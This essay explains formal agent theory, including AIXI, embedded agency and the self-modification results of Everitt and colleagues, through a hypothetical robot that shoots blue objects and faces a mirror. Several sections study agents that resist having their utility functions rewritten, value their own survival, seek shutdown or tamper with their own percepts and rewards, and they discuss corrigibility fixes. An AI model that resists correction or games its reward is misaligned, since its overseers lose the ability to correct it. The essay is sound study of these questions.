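One could instead define death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in the death-state is 0. The agent calculates expected value by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding the results. Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, and neither does a reward of 0, so this kind of agent acts as if death were worth 0, even if nobody specified that value.

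They then consider an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that causes certain, immediate death, which has a value of 0. If the agent's rewards are never negative, it avoids this action as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all its rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so it takes the fatal action.

Suppose that the robot gets the higher of two rewards at half of all steps and the lower one at the rest, with γ = 0.9:

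- With rewards of 1 and 0, carrying on is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and dying is worth 0, so it carries on.
- With rewards of 0 and −1, carrying on is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5 and dying is worth 0, so it ends its program.

The second robot's rewards are the first's with 1 subtracted from each. If neither robot could die, this would lower the value of every plan by 10 and wouldn't affect any choice. But the 1 is subtracted only at steps when the robot is alive, and the reward for being dead stays at 0.

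The same thing happens at the mirror. Suppose the robot still gets its utility for the fatal shot. The bonus robot, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, gets 1 by firing and expects 4.5 by holding fire. If we subtract 1 from all three utilities, it gets 0 by firing and expects −5.5 by holding fire, so it shoots itself. Adding 1 to the penalty robot's utilities has the opposite effect. It would have shot itself before, but now it gets 1 by firing and expects 9 by holding fire, so it holds fire.

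This also affects ordinary machine learning. Imitation learning trains an agent from examples of someone doing the task, and *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test environments for learning algorithms, notes that many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to terminal states. One of its tests has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does badly in the first version and well in the second, but for the wrong reason. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes one proposed remedy, learning a reward for the terminal state instead of leaving it at zero.

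Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be a safety measure. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They admit that such an agent would also be a safety risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) restates the result as a way to build an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. But a surgical robot built this way would stop being useful once it was competent enough to shut itself down.

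### Surviving as evidence of safety

So far, the robot has known what the beam will do. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and Martin and colleagues show that it does this poorly. Whenever it survives a step at which it could have died, it becomes more confident that it is in a safe version of the environment. Only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous version, and it can't learn from that.

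Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that shooting mirrors is harmless and that each shot at a mirror has a 10% chance of ending its program. After 20 shots at mirrors, it is still running. The probability of this was 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, if the shots are dangerous and 100% if they are harmless, so the robot now thinks there is only an 11% chance that they are dangerous. If they are, few robots will survive 20 shots, but all those that do will be wrongly reassured.

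Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to 0 on the course of action it takes, even if the real risk doesn't. The estimate needn't tend to 0 for actions it avoids. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a jump, which would wrongly suggest that jumping is safe. A robot that has never fired at a mirror could likewise keep believing indefinitely that doing so is dangerous.

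### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability should mean death. They know of no strong argument that it usually matches the agent's chance of dying. They also replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories.

If missing probability does mean death, this function must also assign a number to each truncated history, which is one that stops after finitely many steps. The number no longer has to be the sum of the rewards so far, so a designer can decide how bad it is to stop. But Wyeth and Hutter require the function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. A flat penalty of 10 for dying breaks this rule, because a robot that dies after a million steps would still have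 a utility 10 lower than one that never dies. A penalty of 10 is acceptable if the robot discounts it for delay.

Without continuity, there may be no best plan. Suppose a robot doesn't discount, and gets 1 − 1/t for taking its first shot at step t and nothing for later shots. Waiting one more step to shoot is always better, but a robot that waits forever gets nothing.

On the alternative reading, missing probability represents ignorance. If the robot gives 45% to blue and 45% to no blue, the true probability of blue could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that uses the Choquet integral to judge each plan by the worst probability distribution consistent with what it knows.

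They prove that this agrees with the usual value if rewards are never negative and can be 0. The worst that can happen after the predictions run out is a reward of 0 forever, the same value that death had. The two readings can differ when rewards are negative. In the second line of the example above, the robot ended its program because death was worth 0 and carrying on was worth −5. If it treats the missing future as unknown, it has to allow for −1 at every step, or −10 in total. That is worse than −5, so it carries on. In the first line, it still compares 5 with 0. Carrying on is better by 5 in both cases, so adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the choice.

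Judging by the worst case can also make an agent bolder. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen, the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to only 1/2. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability is treated as the chance of death, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth only 2/3. But the lowest possible reward is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst about an unknown future still expects at least 1 at every step. For this agent, always choosing the second action is worth 4/3, so it prefers the second action.

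The better reading depends on why the probability is missing. A robot that knows the beam will stop its program has predicted its own end, and would be wrong to count on at least 1 per step afterwards. The ignorance reading makes more sense when the robot's model makes no prediction about what comes next. Even then, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

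### A robot that guards its code

In these models, the agent values survival only for the rewards that it expects to receive. Ring and Orseau return to the delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own observations, but they put the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They describe a case in which this agent and one that seeks reward behave identically.

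The argument covers a special case in which the reward-seeking agent's program can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original program sets the box to report a reward of 1 for as long as it runs. The agent therefore gets 1 at exactly those steps at which its program is intact, just like the survival agent, so the best behaviour is the same for both.

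The bonus robot would be in a similar position after painting its lens blue, since the only remaining threat would be damage to its equipment or its program. But the paint would also keep it from seeing anyone coming to cause that damage. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't have this problem because it fakes only the reward.

Ring and Orseau think the result also holds for real agents under reasonable circumstances, but whether it does depends on what replaces the program. If the simpleton set the box to report a reward of 1, the agent would get the full reward with or without its original code, so it would have no reason to protect that code.

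A survival agent can keep avoiding an action even after it becomes safe. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it won't find out if the environment later becomes harmless. For example, a survival robot that once lost its program for a moment after entering a blue room might stay out of blue rooms for good.

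Philosophers and AI researchers often claim more broadly that self-preservation helps with so many goals that most capable agents will pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls goals of this kind instrumentally convergent. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several final goals, and that something can help with one of them without helping with the whole set. For example, the blue-hating robot would have its utilities of −1, −2 and 0 if it had one goal worth +1 for each blue thing it shoots and another worth −2 for each blue thing it sees. Over 4.5 expected sightings, survival is worth 4.5 for the first goal and −9 for the second, so the robot would rather not survive.

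### An offer to rewrite the program

A program can also change without ending. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose actions can alter their own future behaviour, whether or not they intend it. In one example, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, which is close to what happens at the mirror.

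In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
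- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified policy will actually do.

Suppose a technician offers to rewrite the bonus robot's "shoot blue" as "shoot nothing". The new utility function gives 1 for every step at which the robot doesn't fire. Nothing blue is in view now, blue appears at half of all later steps, and γ is 0.9.

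| Robot | Value of accepting | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 4.5 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 4.5 | 4.5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0 | 4.5 | Declines |

The hedonistic robot expects to get 1 at every step if it leaves its gun alone, for a discounted total of 1/(1−γ) = 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can't do better than to give itself a utility function that is 1 in every situation. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this by typing a command, and then loses interest in chess. It may still have an interest in survival. If death is worth 0, the rewritten robot would lose 10 if someone switched it off, about twice as much as before the rewrite.

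The ignorant robot knows that it values shooting blue objects and assumes that it will keep shooting them after its program is rewritten. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent assigns the same value to any modification as to no modification, so the robot would let the technician rewrite its program in return for one extra blue object to shoot at, even though it doesn't want to stop shooting.

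The realistic robot predicts that the new program will never fire. Its present utility function assigns that future no value, even though the new program would assign it the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. The robot can still accept harmless changes, such as a rewrite that recognises blue with less computation.

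These agents also act differently in the case from the thread. An ignorant trier expects its program to keep sending commands whatever the beam does to it, so it values firing at +1 and shoots. A realistic trier predicts that the damaged program will send no commands, so it values firing at −3.5 and doesn't shoot. The commenter who said that the robot wouldn't mind damaging its program could have been describing an ignorant trier, even a very patient one.

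A realistic robot that refuses to let its program be rewritten won't necessarily object to being destroyed. The next table gives the value of the later steps for realistic versions of three robots, with death worth 0.

| Robot | Keeps its program | Program shoots nothing | Program ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus robot | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty robot | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Blue-hating robot | −4.5 | −9 | 0 |

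All three robots would decline the technician's offer to rewrite their programs. If the technician offered to end their programs instead, the penalty robot would be indifferent and the blue-hating robot would accept. Rewriting is worse than ending for both of them because the camera stays on, and their present utility functions still count every blue thing that the new program fails to shoot.

### When the refusal fails

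Hibbard had already proved that an agent of roughly this kind won't choose to change its utility function or its discounting. His proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only if it strictly prefers to. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that its modifications are still harmless.

Their result applies to an agent that knows what each modification will do, judges it by its present utility function and chooses perfectly. The utility function must ignore modifications as such and score only what the agent does and perceives, which excludes the survival agent because it scores its own code. The agent's percepts also mustn't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its percepts, so a realistic bonus robot could turn the technician away and then paint its lens blue.

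The condition about percepts fails if other agents can read the robot's program. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) mention in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Suppose a guard will let the robot into a room where blue appears at every step, but only if its program spares every fourth blue object. Inside, the realistic bonus robot would expect 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 instead of 4.5, so it should accept the rewrite.

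The assumption that the robot always chooses the best option is also demanding. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may settle for any option within some small amount ε of the best. Suppose that the technician now offers a program that shoots blue for 38 steps and then shoots nothing. The bonus robot's loss starts only after those 38 steps, so today it amounts to 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09. A perfect realistic robot still declines. One that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 may accept and, after 38 steps, lose a future then worth 5.

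Tětek and colleagues show that, for utilities between 0 and 1, the loss after t steps of possible self-modification can in the worst case be as high as ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it can reach the maximum of 10 by step 45. The loss doesn't grow this way if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor.

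The robot's makers might not want it to refuse. If Homeland Security learned that nurses also wear blue uniforms, it would want to send the technician in quickly, and a realistic robot would resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert a goal into one that makes the agent accept updates. The method works for any goal that places no value on its own preservation, including the bonus robot's. If accepting an update differs from refusing it only in whether the goal survives, the agent can otherwise act as it would have under the original goal. The robot could then shoot blue as well as before until the technician arrived, and let the technician rewrite its program.

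## Can the robot know that the thing in the mirror is itself?

The robots that held fire at the mirror did so because they foresaw what the beam would break. Foreseeing this takes several steps of reasoning, and a robot that gets any of them wrong may fire no matter how much it values its gun.

### From a blue patch to a broken gun

To spare its gun, the robot has to predict that:

- the blue patch is a reflection
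- the reflected object is this robot
- a beam fired at the patch will come back and break the gun
- once the gun is broken, later commands to fire will do nothing

The robot doesn't need to be certain of any of the four steps. With the usual numbers, a robot that scores when its gun fires should hold fire if the chance of losing its later shots is above about 22%. If it gives each step a probability of 69%, assuming the earlier steps are right, the combined probability is 0.69⁴, or about 23%, just enough for it to hold fire. But a robot that is 90% sure of each of the first three steps and only 25% sure of the last gets a combined probability of 18%, so it fires.

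The robot could test the second step by moving. If the turret in the mirror turns every time the robot turns its own, and at the same moment, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong post about the limits of Hutter's ideal learning agent, suggested putting such agents in front of mirrors and having them wiggle their actuators. Another reader, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, reported that Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people can see their own hand holding the pen when they write.

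The robot could do without recognizing itself in the mirror. A beam that hits a flat mirror squarely returns along its own path, so the robot only has to know that the beam starts at its gun. It might not even need the idea of a mirror if it has learned that guns tend to stop working after shots at shiny blue patches. It does need to connect the object the beam will hit with its own later shots.

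### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two agents, only one of whom has to worry about such a link. The other, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can break his controller.

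Emmy is playing real life, and she is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei is a Cartesian agent, which Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic", and Emmy is an embedded agent, one made of parts of the world it acts on. They name four complications that an embedded agent faces, and the robot has all of them:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels. The gun is the robot's output channel, but in front of the mirror it is also the target.
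- It is smaller than its environment. The room contains the robot's computer and much else, so the computer can't store an exact model of the room. The usual method of listing every possible environment and crossing out the wrong ones fails, because the right one isn't on the list.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, so it needs some way to tell which changes to its program would help.
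- It consists of the same kind of parts as its environment. A laser that can burn a blue object can also burn a circuit board.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that these complications overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A large enough environment might also contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear which outputs are its own.

Unlike Alexei, Emmy can also have trouble working out what would happen if she chose differently, because her choice is a fact about the world that she may already know. Suppose the robot has read its own program and is certain that it will fire. It then can't use the usual rule for conditional probability to calculate the expected value of holding fire, because it would have to divide by the probability that it holds fire, which is zero.

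A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do badly in other ways, so going right seems bad to it. The robot could make the same mistake. If it believes that only a fault could make it hold fire, then holding fire would be a sign that it is already broken, and it might wreck a working gun for that reason.

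An agent that reasons by formal proof can even choose the worse option because of what it proves. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. Suppose it proved the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. A robot built this way could give up 4.5 later shots for one now.

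One remedy that Demski and Garrabrant discuss is to make the agent try every action occasionally, so that it learns what each one does. But a robot that fires at each mirror it meets with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of having broken its gun by the hundredth mirror.

### AIXI's loop and the anvil

AIXI is a formal version of Alexei. At each step it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI then uses everything that has happened so far to choose its next action.

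Its hypotheses about the environment are programs that read AIXI's actions and print observations and rewards. Shorter programs count for more, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. If e₁…eₜ are the percepts up to step t and a₁…aₜ are the actions, AIXI's probability for those percepts is, up to a constant factor,

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that print those percepts when they read those actions, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

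The actions are to the right of the double bar because they are inputs, which none of the programs in the sum predicts. When AIXI plans ahead, it assumes that it will choose its later actions by the same calculation as its present one. It also couldn't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't.

According to *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens, because it can't represent the possibility that an outside event could change how it computes. He made the same claim about AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

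The problem affects some parts of the robot more than others. AIXI can easily represent a broken gun, since some programs print the same percepts whether or not they read a command to fire. It can represent a dead camera with a program that prints "no blue" forever. But if the beam erases the instruction to fire, the computer will never send the command again, and none of AIXI's programs can represent that, because in all of them AIXI still chooses the command. Yudkowsky's objection therefore gives a reason to think that AIXI would sacrifice its computer, but no reason to think that it would sacrifice its gun.

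AIXI comes closest to predicting its own end when it considers a program that stops printing. Such programs account for the missing probability that some theorists interpret as death. *The Problem with AIXI* presents the debate about this as a mock dialogue between Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and Rob B, a critic who partly speaks for Yudkowsky. Rob B argues that stopping takes an extra instruction, so some shorter program will always fit the same history and keep printing. Xia answers that an agent that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 could well predict 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B replies that a real agent's history rises and falls irregularly, and every run of zeros in it has so far ended. He asks us to imagine being burned and cut repeatedly while making toast, and then to estimate how likely another attempt is to end the universe.

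A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* objected that AIXI does consider histories that end, because some programs loop forever without printing anything more, and such a program could sometimes be the most plausible one. The reader and the paper could both be right, since AIXI can consider a hypothesis but give it little probability. How probable the hypothesis must be to stop the robot from shooting depends on how much the robot values later attempts. Suppose a robot that scores for each attempt to fire has only two programs left as hypotheses about shooting at the mirror. In the first its percepts continue, and in the second they stop. With γ = 0.9, it holds fire only if the second program is at most one bit longer than the first. With γ = 0.99, it expects 49.5 later attempts instead of 4.5, so it holds fire even if the second program is five bits longer. But at 20 extra bits the odds against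 stopping are about a million to one, and it would need to expect more than a million later attempts to hold fire.

### Learning from a scratched lens or a jammed gun

Xia mainly suggests that AIXI could learn from damage it survives. Engineers could put a magnet next to a fuse, let AIXI see its right arm slow down, and repeat this with other parts until AIXI had an accurate model of its hardware.

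This seems right for the robot's gun. Suppose faint reflections have jammed the gun ten times, and a technician has cleared it each time. While the gun was jammed, the robot's commands hit nothing and earned no points. A hypothesis that includes whether the gun works will predict this history better than one that doesn't, and it could also predict that a stronger reflection would do more lasting damage. The robot could use this hypothesis without thinking of itself as a physical object.

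Rob B's replies mostly concern total destruction. An agent that has learned that grit on its lens spoils the picture might expect to see better after smashing the camera. An agent whose motor has failed before might still expect to act on the world in some other way after losing its body, perhaps by lifting things telepathically. He compares such an agent to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete brain damage frees it.

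AIXI's hypotheses include such possibilities, but that doesn't make them likely. If every scratch so far has made the picture worse, a simple program that fits those observations is more likely to predict a very bad picture than a perfect one. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and finds it can no longer see or act in a place once the machine there is destroyed. A robot with four turrets could learn the same thing by losing three of them. Each loss removes a quarter of its original shots, so it has good reason to expect that losing the last turret will take away the rest.

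The robot's computer is harder to recognize as its own. Another reader imagined AIXI discovering a large computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could make some trivial change to the computer when nothing depended on it, and see whether the effects of its actions changed too. The robot might disconnect one wire, command a shot and find that the turret doesn't fire. It would then have the same reason to protect the computer as the gun, since its commands pass through both.

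It still wouldn't have learned that the computer chooses the commands. If it is told that the beam will destroy the computer, it expects to keep deciding to fire and to find that nothing comes out. This mistake doesn't matter for a robot that values the firing, because it would predict no more shots even if it knew the truth. The trier, which values sending the command, makes the same mistake as the ignorant trier: it fires because it predicts 4.5 more attempts that it will never make.

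Some damage also erases the evidence that it happened. Rob B points out that AIXI can't learn much from an experiment that makes it forget the experiment. If the beam wiped the last hundred steps from the robot's memory, the robot would know no more about mirrors afterward than it did before.

The robot might instead learn from other robots. The reader who suggested the mirrors also wanted to put two identical agents in a room so that each might recognise the other. Someone replied that an agent would still receive input after its twin was destroyed, so the destruction would be just another observation, and that the twin is too large for an AIXItl to model in full. The first reader then proposed letting several AIXItls read each other's inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the others would read garbage from it and might decide to avoid anvils. But a robot can learn about guns just by seeing another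 robot's gun melt and noticing that its own looks the same, without reading the other robot's inputs or modelling its whole computer.

Xia also proposes punishing AIXI slightly whenever it approaches danger. A heat sensor on the muzzle could deduct points from the robot when faint reflections warmed the gun, much as pain warns people about injuries. Rob B objects that AIXI would learn to fear only small, brief punishments, and might jump off a cliff to see whether there was a large reward at the bottom. It would also notice that the punishments stopped when nobody was near the button. A sensor fixed to the gun would keep working when nobody was nearby, but the robot would still learn to fear only small, brief punishments.

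Even successful learning can leave the robot unable to predict what would happen if it fired at the mirror. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but not in general the value of those it doesn't take, such as jumping off a cliff it always avoids. The robot could fire at the mirror to find out, but it may lose its gun by doing so.

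### Letting the agent predict its own actions

The obvious fix is to remove the barrier between the agent's actions and its world, for example by connecting its output channel to its own code so that its actions can change that code. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* notes that AIXItl modified this way is no longer AIXItl. One reply is that the agent would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of what its changes would do.

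Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a gentler repair. Their "joint AIXI" has hypotheses about the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so the rules that explain its percepts also have to explain its actions. It predicts the next percept in the ordinary way, by conditioning on everything before it:

P(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = P(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / P(a₁e₁…aₜ)

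The agent's own action therefore becomes evidence about the world. Suppose the robot thinks the blue patch is equally likely to be a harmless poster or a mirror that will break its gun. It also believes robots like itself always fire at posters but fire at only one mirror in ten. When joint AIXI considers firing, it conditions on that action, and its probability of a mirror drops from 50% to 1 in 11, or about 9%. This is below the 22% threshold, so it shoots. Ordinary AIXI would stay at 50% and not shoot.

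Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. This is hard to prove because none of joint AIXI's hypotheses can reproduce the calculation that chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter prove their negative result in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. For the robot, this is a gun that fires exactly when the program commands it to, with one point for each shot. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it actually gets tends to zero. It remains uncertain at infinitely many steps that the reward will match the action. If it were only 90% confident at 50 such steps, those steps alone would bring the total probability down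 to about 0.5%. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment without trouble.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial pattern if someone else picks its actions in the worst possible way. The bad sequence of actions can't be computable, and joint AIXI might never produce it when it chooses its own actions. They say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, and none of their theorems is about anvils or damaged hardware.

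Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we rescale them at each step to add up to exactly 1, the agent does eventually learn to predict any computable environment that involves no chance, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance, but the question is open.

The theorem covers a world in which shooting a mirror breaks the gun. A rescaled joint AIXI that fired at a mirror would in time become confident that its commands no longer did anything. But the theorem assumes that percepts never stop, so it doesn't apply if the shot ends the program. It also sets no limit on how long the learning takes and concerns only the actions the agent actually takes, so it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction before the first shot.

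Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets programs reason about other programs that use the same device. The agent's hypotheses can then include the agent itself, so there is no longer any reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. But it still has unlimited computing power, and they find it unclear how it would handle improving itself. Orseau and Ring went furthest in treating the agent as part of its environment. In their model, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, so the beam could change the robot's program as easily as anything else in the room. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

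### A twin behind the glass

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the reflective-oracle approach. Its agents have hypotheses about "universes" that each describe the agent together with its surroundings, including how the agent learns. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses (a condition called a grain of truth), the agent's predictions converge on the truth. A hypothesis also covers the agent's later actions, so it could describe a robot that stops sending commands after a beam hits it, which ordinary AIXI's hypotheses can't do. A trier that gave this hypothesis significant weight would have a reason to protect its program. But the robot needs experience before its predictions converge, and it may not survive its first shot at a mirror.

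The framework is mainly about agents that predict each other. It applies to the mirror if we replace the glass with an open window and put an identical robot on the other side, in the same position. Both robots are blue, and each beam would break the other's gun just after both had a chance to fire. Each robot gets one point for each shot it fires and expects to fire 4.5 more later if its gun survives. The table gives the first robot's total.

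| | The twin fires | The twin holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fires | 1 | 5.5 |
| The robot holds fire | 0 | 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the twin does, the robot gets one point more by firing, but each gets only 1 if both fire and 4.5 if both hold fire. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The robot's choice doesn't cause the twin's, so a robot that follows this theory fires and loses its gun. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reason in line with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome to expect given that the agent takes it. A robot that reasons this way expects its twin to make the same choice, so it compares 1 with 4.5 and holds fire. It does so as long as it thinks the probability of a match is above about 61%.

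In front of a real mirror, the reflected beam appears only because the robot fires, so the robot should hold fire under both theories. The causal robot therefore needs to know whether it is looking at itself or at a twin, but the evidential robot can hold fire without finding out.

### A pistol mistaken for a hair dryer

A robot's model can be of the right kind and still be inaccurate. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard concedes that his remedy for wireheading requires an accurate model of the world, but adds that an agent without one will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

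Such an accident wouldn't show that Hibbard didn't mind being shot. Similarly, a patient robot that would give up a great deal to keep its gun might still fire at the mirror because it mistakes the mirror for a blue poster. A myopic robot might predict the damage perfectly and fire anyway. The shot and the broken gun would be the same in both cases. The commenter who specified that the robot *knew* its gun was fragile was trying to rule out the first robot's kind of mistake.

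The patient and myopic robots should act differently if someone corrects their mistake. Suppose both watch ten other robots fire at mirrors and lose their guns. The patient robot now has good evidence that the blue patch isn't a poster, so it should hold fire, while the myopic one should fire as before. But a robot that keeps firing after seeing this isn't necessarily indifferent. A patient trier with AIXI's kind of model could watch ten beams destroy ten computers and ten robots stop sending commands, and still expect to go on sending its own.

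## Can any preference explain what the robot does?

Alexander's robot runs a fixed program, so it fires at the blue-tinted mirror no matter what the beam will break or how long the mirror stays there. A preference can explain the program only if it favours firing in every version of the case, and most of the farsighted robots with preferences don't fire in at least one version.

A myopic preference explains what the robot does, because at a discount factor of 0 only the present shot counts. But the preference must be for trying to fire, because the program keeps sending the command to fire whenever the camera reports blue, even after the beam has wrecked the gun. A myopic robot that valued the firing itself, and knew its gun was broken, would gain nothing by sending the command, so its preference wouldn't predict that behaviour.

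Even the myopic trier's preference covers only part of the program. It doesn't settle what the robot does when it sees no blue, and a robot could satisfy it by sending the command while its turret pointed at the ceiling. To cover the rest, we have to add preferences for always aiming at the blue area, for never firing at anything else, such as a grey wall, and for moving forward by a set distance, each of which just restates an instruction from the program.

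### A utility function that fits everything

If we keep adding preferences like these, we end up with a utility function that rewards whatever the program does. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to write one for any agent. Given the agent's policy, a history h and an action a,

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't

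An agent scores 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it departs from it. The policy therefore seems to maximise U, whatever the policy is.

The mirror case shows that U needs a small repair. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that blue appears at half of all later steps and that a robot scores nothing once its program has ended. If the beam ends the program, firing is worth 1. Holding fire scores 0 now but lets the robot follow the program at every later step, which is worth 9. A robot that maximised U would therefore hold fire, even though the program would fire. A commenter on Shah's post noticed the general problem and suggested giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy.

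The table gives the value of firing minus the value of holding fire under both functions. The policy is the program as its engineers originally wrote it.

| What the beam does | Original function | Repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the gun or the camera | +1 | +10 |
| Erases the instruction to fire | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| Ends the program | −8 | +1 |

With the repaired function, firing is better in every row. But the construction doesn't depend on blue or on shooting. We could do the same for a robot that fires only at yellow, or one that spins on the spot, by putting its policy into the formula.

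Suppose that a robot sees blue or no blue at each of three steps, and each time either fires or doesn't. There are two possible sequences of observations by the first step, four by the second and eight by the third, so the robot has to choose in 14 situations and has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies. Each policy maximises some version of U, so learning that the robot maximises some utility function over histories doesn't rule out any of them. The myopic preference for trying rules out all but 2⁷, or 128, because half of the 14 sequences end in blue and the preference fixes the robot's choice after each of those seven.

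The all-fitting function also can't predict anything new, because we have to know what the policy does after every history before we can write the function down. Someone who has watched the robot shoot twenty blue cells, but has never seen it meet a hologram, could write one function that gives 1 for firing at holograms and another that gives 1 for ignoring them. Both fit the twenty shots. Reading the program would settle which function is right, but we could then predict the robot's behavior from the program without using the function. This is an extreme case of the overfitting that Alexander warned about.

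### Coherence arguments

Shah was responding to coherence arguments about advanced AI. According to these arguments, an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales describes how people use this idea to predict that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

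For example, suppose a robot spends one unit of charge to go from a hospital ward to the corridor, another to go on to the laboratory, and a third to return to the ward. It ends up where it started, with three fewer units of charge. If it cares only about its location and its charge, it would have done better to stay put. But if it cares about its whole history, it may prefer the round trip. Only one history ever happens, so no sequence of moves could prove that the robot's ranking of histories is inconsistent.

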